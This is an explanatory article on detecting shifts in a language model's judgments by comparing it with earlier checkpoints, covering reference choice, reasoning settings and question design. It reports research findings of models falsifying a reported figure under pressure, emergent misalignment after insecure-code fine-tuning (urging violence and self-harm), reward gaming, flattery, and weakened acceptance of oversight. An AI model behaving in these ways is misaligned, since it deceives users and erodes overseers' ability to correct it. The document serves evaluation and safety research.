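# Comparing a language model with its earlier checkpoints to detect shifts in judgment

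## What is compared, and what can make a model's judgments shift

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints of the same model can give different answers to the same question. A judgment is the position a model takes when asked what is right, acceptable or preferable. Drift is a measured difference in judgments between an earlier version of the model and a later one. It can be harmful or beneficial, so the term applies whether a model starts or stops approving of bribery.

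To look for drift, a researcher keeps one earlier version frozen as the reference model, asks it and the later model the same questions, and compares their answers. Measuring the difference takes only subtraction, but identifying its cause is hard because training is only one of the things that can change a model's answer.

A model's judgments are also only part of its behavior. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct a story about Dana, a hospital administrator. The hospital earns a bonus if emergency-room waits average under thirty minutes, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. Asked what Dana should do, the model settled on reporting the true average of thirty-eight minutes, but when the prompt cast the model as Dana, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs. A comparison of judgments alone would miss a change in how often the model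 falsifies the figure.

### From base model to assistant

Training has two phases, and Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows them clearly because its developers published the whole process. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, the model first learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, followed by smaller, more selective collections. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training to act as an assistant. (Even here the line is a little blurred: the developers deliberately mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training.)

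Everything after that is post-training, which has three stages for Olmo 3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to favor whatever earned the reward. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints from every stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) lists similar stage-by-stage releases for two other open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Researchers can use these checkpoints to look for the stage at which a judgment shifted.

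Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This changes no weights, but the answer then depends on the reasoning text as well as on the question. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one set of weights can work with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, the model fills a marked block with its reasoning and then answers. With reasoning off, the software leaves that block empty and the model answers directly. Users can also set a reasoning budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may use for reasoning. At that limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer now. The models' ability to answer from half-finished reasoning was a by-product of training on both modes, and Qwen's developers did not train for it directly.

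Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models start from the same base model but go through separate post-training, one to reason at length and the other to answer without reasoning. Comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because their weights also differ.

### Three sources of a shift

The most obvious source of a shift in judgment is a change in the weights, which can come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or training a model on its own outputs. How a model is trained matters a good deal. Meta and the Allen Institute each post-trained the same Llama 3.1 base weights. Reblitz-Richardson found that Meta's version more often chose actions it had judged wrong when it was under pressure than when the pressure was removed. The test detected no such gap in the Allen Institute's version, Tulu 3.

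Harmless training data can also shift a model's judgments. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct medical advice, and its refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points. That result was exploratory and based on 35 questions, but Kaplan cites earlier work with the same finding. Kaplan also cites a reinforcement learning experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned to game its reward on coding tasks and became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Models are now routinely trained on their own outputs. In one stage of Qwen3's post-training, for example, the reasoning examples were answers the model had generated at the previous stage, filtered for quality.

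Turning on reasoning can also shift a model's judgments, even when its weights stay the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on. Between 1% and 9% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. The low figure is weak evidence that reasoning has little effect, because one of the two models at 1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used an average of only 33 reasoning tokens, about a sentence or two. The model at 9%, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 2,639.

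The third source is the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it starts to write. Morally irrelevant changes to the prompt can shift a model's judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing how a dilemma was presented, such as by moving the instructions, flipped between 17.2% and 22.9% of the verdicts of four reasoning models. Those rates exceed Madur's, but the two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison doesn't establish which effect is larger.

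Evidence is mixed on whether harmful examples in the prompt shift a model's judgments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice, without any training, produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while examples of insecure code produced none. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, and Qwen3.5-9B's answers moved by less than one point. But Kaplan ran that test only with reasoning on, so the examples might have had more effect on direct answers.

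The prompt is the easiest of the three to control: send both models exactly the same text. Weights and reasoning need more care.

### The four cells

Comparing a model with a frozen checkpoint isolates the effect of training only if both models use the same reasoning setting. Suppose a company's old model answered directly and its new one reasons first. If their judgments differ, the cause may be the new weights, the reasoning, or both. Rerunning the old model without reasoning will not show which of these is responsible.

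To fix this, the researcher runs both sets of weights both ways, which gives four cells. For each cell, the researcher records the share of answers that match a chosen position, such as refusing to deceive a customer. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | A = 80% | B = 90% |
| Later weights | C = 60% | D = 88% |

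The effects are differences between cells:

- The training effect is C − A with reasoning off (here −20 points) and D − B with reasoning on (−2 points).
- The reasoning effect is B − A for the earlier weights (+10 points) and D − C for the later weights (+28 points).
- The interaction is the difference between the two training effects, (D − B) − (C − A), or +18 points. The difference between the two reasoning effects, (D − C) − (B − A), gives the same number.

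If the interaction is zero, training has the same effect with or without reasoning, and either column of the table shows it. Here the interaction is large. Reasoning offsets most of the effect of training, so someone who tested only with reasoning on would report a change of two points. Kaplan found a similar pattern in practice, with a 30-point drop when reasoning was off that almost disappeared when it was on.

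The company that compares its old model answering directly (A) with its new model reasoning first (D) sees an apparent improvement of 8 points. That figure is the sum of a training effect of −20, a reasoning effect of +10 and an interaction of +18. Averaging the two training effects is also misleading, because the average of −11 points matches neither the −20-point effect when the models answer directly nor the −2-point effect when they reason first.

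A share can stay the same even when verdicts change, for example when ten flip one way and ten flip the other, so it is safer to take the differences question by question before averaging. Percentages also can't exceed 100%. When B and D are both close to that limit, a training effect has little room to appear in the right-hand column, and some of the interaction may reflect that lack of room.

The table can make the two modes look more separate than they are. Madur notes that the lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, so its "off" cell is a "minimal" cell. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that, in tests on an earlier generation, models trained for both modes did not fully separate them. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, have no reasoning mode and fill only the left-hand column.

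### Why the questions must reach beyond the training data

After a developer fine-tunes a model to write code, testing its coding and perhaps asking some questions about software ethics is not enough to detect shifts in its judgment. Jan Betley and colleagues showed why in a result first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. The prompts in the training data did not ask for flawed code, and nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or people. Yet the fine-tuned model's answers changed on all of these. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model argued for wiping out humanity, recommended violence as a fast way to get money and encouraged users to electrocute themselves. This effect is now called emergent misalignment. According to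 *Follow the Gradient* (2026), it did not appear in two sets of control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. So fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect, and apparently neither was fine-tuning on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known figure for the effect, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding on GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across two training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters.

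This makes emergent misalignment from insecure code a good deal less common than its fame suggests, but it does little to weaken the case for asking questions unrelated to the training task. Other training data can shift small models too, as Kaplan found with harmful medical advice and a model of nine billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's measurements also show that a test confined to the training task can miss misalignment entirely. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they trained, misalignment was undetectable at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the coding task, and appeared only afterwards. A coding test would have shown only that the model had nearly finished learning the task at step 8 and had finished by step 40.

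Unrelated questions should also cover more than one subject. Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models with copies fine-tuned on 13 datasets, excluding questions within each dataset's own subject. They scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had quite different mixes of misbehavior, which a single total would have hidden.

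Questions on a wide range of subjects can still miss a shift that depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the resulting GPT-4o models' answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. The researchers also found that the teaching-purposes control produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 after all, when the questions contained cues from the training prompts.

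### Reviewing a model by its differences

The idea of examining only what changed in a model comes from software development. Programmers keep their code in version control systems, which store every version and can show the lines that differ between any two. A reviewer who trusts the old version can concentrate on this list of differences, called a "diff".

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues proposed reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by examining how it has changed from a version already in use, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trace the proposal to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and to a talk that Chris Olah, a member of the team, gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. The phrase "model diffing" reached a wider audience in November 2019 through evhub's Alignment Forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The post describes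 a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, which could let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. Olah replied that the summary was pretty accurate and gave much of the credit to colleagues.

Many researchers still use "model diffing" in a narrower sense, for the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. In the broader sense, it covers any comparison of two models by their outputs, activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) or weights. Its main appeal is that it might find changes nobody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that it could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release. They call this hypothetical, and they did not run the comparison.

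The analogy with software is imperfect. A software diff is complete, and a programmer can read it. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's also gives a complete list of changes, but nobody can read those billions of numbers as a change of opinion. Researchers have to rely on samples of answers or partial reconstructions of what happens inside the model. Either can leave something out, so any comparison with an earlier checkpoint should be evaluated by which shifts it catches and which it misses.

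## Choosing the earlier model and keeping it fixed

Researchers can attribute a shift only to differences between the two models, so what the result means depends on which reference model they choose. They usually have four candidates.

| Reference model | What separates it from the later model | What the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | All of post-training | What did post-training do as a whole? |
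| Earlier checkpoint from the same run | The training steps in between | When did the judgment shift, and during which stage? |
| Previous release | Everything the developer changed | What will users find different? |
| Matched fine-tune, a copy trained on harmless data of the same size and kind | The content of the suspect data | Did that content cause the shift? |

(When a model trains on its own outputs in repeated rounds, the earlier checkpoint can come from the first round or the latest one, and the two can give different answers.)

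### The base model

The base model precedes all post-training, which makes it seem the natural starting point, but it is also the hardest checkpoint to question. It only continues text, and a bare moral question could be the start of an exam paper, an advice column or a forum thread in which people disagree. The model can continue the text as any of these, so its answer depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

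Researchers therefore format the prompt so that a direct answer is the most likely continuation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put the word "Response:" after each question when they tested base models. If only the base model gets this format, some of the difference between the two models' answers may come from the prompt.

Even with a good format, most of the difference between a base model and a finished assistant is intended. Developers want the assistant to answer questions, decline dangerous requests and keep a consistent voice, so a large rise in refusals mostly shows that post-training worked. The base model is more useful for the narrower question of whether post-training also gave the assistant opinions that nobody intended to teach.

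### A checkpoint from the same training run

Two checkpoints from one training run share an architecture, starting weights and all the training up to the earlier checkpoint, so they differ only in the training steps between them. A series of such checkpoints can show when a judgment shifted and what the model was training on at the time.

Bhatia and colleagues built such a series for four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They grouped the prompts by subject and picked 11 topics on which people hold clearly different values, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. After removing purely factual questions, they drew 50 from each topic, for a total of 550.

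At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o acted as the judge model and gave each answer a probability of supporting, opposing or being neutral on the topic. Averaging those probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives v(t, s), the expected share of stance s at checkpoint t. The researchers defined two measures from it, taking t and t′ as the start and end of a training stage:

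- Drift magnitude is v(t′, s) − v(t, s). A value of 0.38 means that the stance's share rose by 38 percentage points.
- Drift time is the number of steps the model takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value of v, divided by the total number of steps in the stage. A value of 0.09 means that it got there after 9% of the training.

The labels look sound. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of a much larger sample. The two measures need to be read together. Magnitude compares only the endpoints, so a stance that rises and then falls back to where it started scores zero. Drift time can be short just because a stance hardly moved and was close to its extreme from the start.

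The largest early shifts came during supervised fine-tuning. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

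Those two runs had the same base model and starting measurement, so the word "Response:" in the prompt format cannot explain why one became 37 points more neutral than the other. The difference can be explained by the training data. Bhatia and colleagues applied the same kind of labeling to the relevant examples in each set and found that 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models took on the stance of their data, although both sets are mainly meant to teach a model to follow instructions. "Neutral" here includes refusals as well as balanced answers. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% read as refusals, so the model may have partly learned to avoid the subject.

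Preference training, the stage after fine-tuning, caused less drift, though Bhatia and colleagues slightly understate it when they describe it as minimal to none. They tried three algorithms on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, they report results for three topics under each algorithm, and the neutral share fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. The largest single change was a rise of 0.27 in support for action on climate change, which is not trivial compared with the 0.38 from fine-tuning.

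They explain convincingly why the effect is usually smaller. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style, so the model gets little signal about which stance to favor. To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With the supporting answer marked as preferred, direct preference optimization raised support on immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, did not change support. So preference training can shift a judgment a long way if the paired answers take opposing stances and the algorithm lets the model move away from its starting point.

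A checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning is too late to serve as the "before" model, because much of the shift may have happened in the first tenth of that stage. Even 0.09 may be an overestimate of the fraction of training the shift took. The training settings imply a run of about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so 9% of training is roughly the first saved checkpoint, and the figure would be the same if the shift had finished at step 100. It makes sense for developers to save often at the start (at steps 25, 50, 100, 200 and so on) and less often later.

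Saving checkpoints only at the start would also be a mistake, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model, trained on insecure code, misalignment appeared only after the model had learned nearly all of the coding task. A sensible minimum is the base model, several checkpoints early in fine-tuning, a few spread over the rest, and one at the end of every stage. Storage is rarely an obstacle for models of this size. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes, so twenty checkpoints take about 320 gigabytes.

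### The previous release

Users and regulators mostly care whether the new version of a product judges differently from the old one. Comparing successive releases shows this directly but gives little evidence about the cause, because a new release may have a new base model, a different size, new post-training data and new default instructions all at once.

Successive releases differ by more than chance. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of trustworthiness, using three prompt templates for each benchmark. Across the 180 evaluations, averaging 200 questions each, the average change between neighboring generations was well above what they would expect had nothing changed. The result held when they left out any one benchmark or family. But they averaged the size of the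 changes without their direction, so the figure cannot show whether the models became more or less trustworthy.

Studies of moral and personal values have found more stability. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave moral vignettes to models on six platforms and found stable profiles with few exceptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values from social psychology, such as achievement and tradition. They tested more than one version of several model families. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, which are several releases apart, have the same top three values (stimulation, self-direction and hedonism), with the second and third swapped.

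These findings are compatible because a profile is an average, which can stay stable while individual verdicts flip. Profiles are therefore useful for describing a model family but poor for finding a specific shift. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by M. Z. Naser, which traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, and objects that such studies never include an estimate of the smallest change they could have detected. A finding of "mostly stable" is hard to interpret without that estimate.

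### A matched fine-tune

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on medical advice, some of it bad, and the new model complies with more harmful requests. Comparing it with the model before fine-tuning doesn't separate the effect of the bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself, because fine-tuning on any data can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

Kaplan separated them with a matched fine-tune. The training data had 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan trained one copy of the model on the harmful answers and another on the correct ones, keeping the questions, settings and amount of training the same so that only the content of the answers differed.

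The choice of reference changed the result substantially. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the matched copy trained on correct advice refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%. Training on harmful advice seems to have lowered the refusal rate by 25 points relative to the unmodified model, but by 16 relative to the matched copy. The other 9 points also appeared after training on correct advice, although a gap that small is within the noise of a 35-question test.

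The side effect was much larger in other settings, such as Kaplan's 19-point drop on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen with reasoning off, correct advice alone lowered refusals by 31 points. A company that had only the unmodified model for comparison might have looked for bad data that was not there. The Qwen figure is also exploratory. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more, so the Qwen result is firmer than the Llama result, which is borderline.

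The problem does not affect every kind of question. Correct advice did not make either model worse on questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task does not require. The two references would have led to much the same conclusion on those questions. But nobody can know in advance which questions will be unaffected. A matched copy is, if anything, more necessary for measurements taken inside the model. Kaplan found that correct advice moved an internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, with no matching decline in behavior.

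A good match can be hard to make. For a second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so Kaplan had another model, gpt-oss-120b, write prudent ones of similar length and tone. Any remaining differences in style would look like effects of bad advice. A control can also shift in ways that the usual questions don't reveal. The control models trained on insecure code for teaching purposes appeared unaffected until Dubiński and colleagues added cues from the training prompts to their questions.

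Comparing against a matched fine-tune also misses part of the change users will experience. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse less often whatever the data contains, the comparison excludes that drop even though it affects users. Kaplan therefore recommends testing the unmodified model, the matched copy and the copy trained on the suspect data. Comparing the suspect copy with the unmodified model measures the total change, and comparing it with the matched copy shows how much of that change the suspect content caused.

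### How a frozen model changes anyway

All of this assumes that the reference model stays the same. For a model behind a company's interface, that assumption has failed repeatedly.

In the classic demonstration, as Kaplan recounts, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of the questions, which gives some idea of how much change to expect from chance alone.

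*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more drastic case. The study used 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one model plays a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theory over a 20-turn conversation. A judge model counts good responses, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as flattery or endorsing the delusion. In SpiralBench's own run in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good. When Kirgis and colleagues queried the same model name in October, they found roughly the reverse.

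The two runs came from different teams, but a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the change, because GPT-4o appeared in both and scored about the same each time. A stronger caveat is that "gpt-5-chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using, and OpenAI can point it at a new version at any time, which makes such a name unsuitable for a reference model. Still, the change was large enough that a safety result from August would have been badly wrong by October.

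The interface used to reach the model also affects the results. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface, even though OpenAI's documentation presents the two as serving the same model. An old result from one interface therefore can't be used as a baseline for a new result from the other.

A fixed identifier, which a provider promises not to reassign, is the safer choice, but even this may not be enough. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to matched moral questions in June and August. Anthropic's documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. With reasoning off, the effect of the order of the answer options fell by about half in seven weeks, from −0.176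 to −0.091. A related measure, how much the answers depended on whether the question asked if the model approves or opposes, stayed at −0.273. The model also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had previously answered.

The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. It is also a change in how the model responds to the layout of a question, and its moral positions may have held steady. Huang could not identify the cause. The weights may well have stayed fixed, since Anthropic says the software around them, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change. Either way, a later model could seem to have drifted from an earlier checkpoint when it was the checkpoint's responses that had changed.

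Some hosted models are more stable. Huang sent identical prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 four weeks apart, and 97.5% of the answers matched. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested two weeks apart, 98.8% matched. A researcher needs to run similar repeats to know whether a model is stable.

Running the weights on one's own hardware removes the provider as a source of variation, but some variation remains. Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B on different rented servers, and its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points. This is small compared with a 30-point drop, but as large as the smallest shifts the test was built to detect. To address this in the later experiments, Kaplan served the original model and its fine-tuned copies side by side on the same machine.

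For each comparison, researchers should generally rerun the reference model alongside the later model rather than compare new answers with an old score. Besides the weights, they should fix the prompt template, any system instructions, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the software that runs the model. They should also keep the judge model fixed, because if a hosted judge changes between rounds of scoring, the scores can differ even when both models stay the same. Saving every answer in full guards against this, because one judge can then score the old and new answers together.

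When the reference is a hosted model, Huang recommends recording the date of every answer and repeating a matched subset of the questions before merging data from different times. If the repeated answers match the earlier ones, the researcher has some reason to trust the rest. If they differ, the size of the change roughly indicates how much of the apparent drift to discount.

### Who can get an earlier checkpoint

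Developers who saved their checkpoints have the most choice. They can compare any two checkpoints, and they can rerun a training stage with harmless data to make a matched fine-tune.

Users of open models depend on which checkpoints the developer published. Many releases, including Llama 3.1, offer only a base model and a finished one, while Olmo 3, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B also offer checkpoints from the stages in between. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model can also create the missing checkpoints by repeating a similar training run, as Bhatia and colleagues did, but the result shows what that recipe does, not what happened in the developer's own training. A downloaded copy also has the advantage that nobody can update or withdraw it.

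Outsiders studying closed models have the least access to earlier versions. They can query an old release only while the provider keeps it running, and they never see the checkpoints between releases. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a future comparison possible in principle, but it helps outside researchers only if the company also lets someone run the models.

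For these researchers, saved answers are the only reference that is sure to last. Kirgis and colleagues could detect the reversal in ChatGPT-5 because SpiralBench had kept its August results. They narrowed those results to the 14 prompts they had used themselves. But once the old model is gone, nobody can ask it anything new, so an outsider who expects to need a baseline should ask a wide range of questions while the model is still available. Each question should be asked several times, with reasoning both on and off if the model allows it.

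## Writing the questions and reading the judgments

Even with a suitable reference model, a comparison can fail because of the questions or the scoring. Software developers catch unnoticed breakage with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests they run on every new version. Researchers can build a similar suite of questions to check a model's judgments. A changed answer is a reason to look closer, but it may be an improvement.

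Requiring the new text to match the old is too strict, because a model can express the same judgment in many ways. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared two kinds of test for AI agents that revise their own skills. Tests that required an exact match with a stored output lost 26.2 percentage points when requests were reworded, while tests of the behavior itself lost 5.8. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a compact suite of core tasks and past failures whenever the model or its prompt templates change. The comparison flags breaches such as a weaker refusal, but not differences in wording.

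### Choosing what to ask about

For the experiments on medical advice, Kaplan used three sets of questions, or batteries, each covering one dimension of behavior.

| Battery | Questions | Counts as aligned | Counts as not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 30, each in six paraphrases | Declines resources or access its task does not need | Seeks them, or hedges |
| Accepting oversight | 30, each in six paraphrases | Accepts being stopped or modified | Refuses, or accepts only conditionally |
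| Harmful requests | 35, without paraphrases, from the benchmark HarmBench | Refuses | Complies |

The paraphrases protect against a result that depends on one unlucky wording. They add less evidence than new questions would, because a model tends to answer all six versions of a question alike.

Kaplan reviewed every question in the first two batteries against four criteria:

- No reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is the aligned one.
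- If the right answer depends on who has authority, the setting establishes it, for example through the operator's instructions. (A model may be right to ignore a user who merely claims to be its developer.)
- On self-interest, a model does not have to seek the extra resources to count as misaligned. Accepting them is enough.
- A question in a chat does not ask the model to do something it has no means of doing, such as sending an email. It asks what the model would do.

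The last rule keeps the questions answerable, but it means the batteries test only what a model says it would do. A model may act differently, as the story of Dana and the waiting times showed.

Kaplan chose the first two dimensions after a pilot with 47 questions covering seven dimensions. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on purely harmful medical advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise (the interval ran from −8.2 to +2.4). But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. Both falls were hidden in the overall score because it averages seven equally weighted dimensions, so an 18-point fall in one lowers it by less than 3 points.

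*Alteron* (2026) describes a similar problem in text classifiers. An updated version can perform better overall and still fail more often on inputs where its decision should have stayed the same. A suite should therefore report each dimension separately.

Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had moved. Reusing the old ones would probably have exaggerated the effect, because part of any unusually large drop is luck. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. The main experiments also retested harmful requests, with the HarmBench questions, but not the other four dimensions. The pilot had too few questions to rule out smaller shifts in those four. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of how to measure drift, but a developer who wants to catch unexpected shifts should keep testing all seven dimensions.

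### Deciding in advance how to count the answers

If researchers choose the answer categories after reading the answers, they can easily choose ones that produce a result. Even sensible categories involve debatable choices. Kaplan counts hedging as not aligned, so a model that only became more cautious would seem less aligned.

The comparison also needs a rule for handling replies that miss the point of the question. Some of the models' replies discussed the user's situation when the question was about the model's own conduct, and the judge model still had to categorize each one. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the main findings held but three marginal ones disappeared, including an apparent 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen.

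Refusals to answer need their own category. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 questions from opinion polls to GPT-4. The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version only 22.1%, often explaining that it had no personal opinions. Without a separate category, support for almost every position would have appeared to fall sharply.

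The suite should also balance the expected answers. An early version of the same study tested whether GPT-4 could recognize prime numbers, but all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that a model would seem to lose this ability if it merely switched its usual guess from "prime" to "composite". Chen and colleagues later reported results on a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, where accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, because the June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite. A moral suite in which the aligned answer is always "no" has the same weakness, because a model that has started to say "no" more often will look more ethical.

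The reference model shouldn't already answer nearly every question perfectly. With reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer to about 97% of the self-interest questions, which leaves almost no room to detect improvement. A score that high can also hide a decline. If a model's answers follow a logistic curve, a shift that lowers the rate of aligned answers from 50% to 27% on one question would lower it only from 98% to about 95% on another. Replacing yes-or-no labels with a finer scale did not help Kaplan, because 97% of the same copy's replies already had the top score of 7.

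This requirement is in tension with the first of the four criteria, since questions with an undisputed answer are often the ones a model gets right every time. One solution is to keep the right answer clear but make the wrong one more tempting, for instance by adding that the extra access would let the model finish sooner. A researcher who picks questions because the reference model gave mixed answers to them should then collect fresh answers from that model, because some of the questions will have drawn mixed answers only by chance. A few settled questions are still worth keeping, because a model that suddenly gets them wrong has changed a great deal.

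### What a yes-or-no answer contains

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but a model may answer "yes" because it approves, because it favors that word, or because it favors whichever option is listed in that position. Huang cites earlier research in which models were asked whether they approve of an action and, separately, whether they oppose it. They gave the same answer to both questions far too often.

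Huang separated these influences using 20 moral dilemmas. In each, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations, answered 1.35 million prompts. The basic unit is the flip pair, two versions of a question that pose the same decision but reverse one feature.

Suppose the feature is the word. If the question is "Do you approve?", a model in favor of the action answers "yes", and if the question is "Do you oppose?", it answers "no". Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors the action when "yes" is the favorable answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then:

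- z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favor).
- b = p₊ − p₋ measures the pull of the word, which is positive toward "yes" and negative toward "no".

The probabilities below are invented.

| | p₊ ("Do you approve?") | p₋ ("Do you oppose?") | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Later model | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

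A researcher who asks only whether the model approves will report that support rose by 30 points, while one who asks only whether it opposes will report that support fell by 30 points. The stance, z, is the same in both models, and the only change is that a tendency to answer "no" has become a tendency to answer "yes". The formula fails when this tendency is overwhelming. If a model says "yes" to everything, p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0, so z is zero whatever the model's stance.

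This pair still mixes the word with its position, so Huang also reversed the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. (With "no" first, the two pulls oppose each other, which implies a bias of about −0.49.)

A model can also tend to affirm whatever a question proposes. To measure this tendency, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, independently varied the question's verb, the meaning of the labels and the order of the options, and then averaged out the effects of the labels and the order. For Sonnet 4.5, the tendency was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, it was +0.42. Luna's apparent bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, so an audit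 that only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have missed the tendency.

The tendency reappeared with every set of neutral labels Huang tried, so it does not depend on the letters A and B. Whether it affects Luna's ordinary yes-or-no answers is less clear. In those answers, "yes" is both the word and the affirmative verdict, so a net bias near zero could mean that two opposing biases cancel out or that the tendency arises only with neutral labels.

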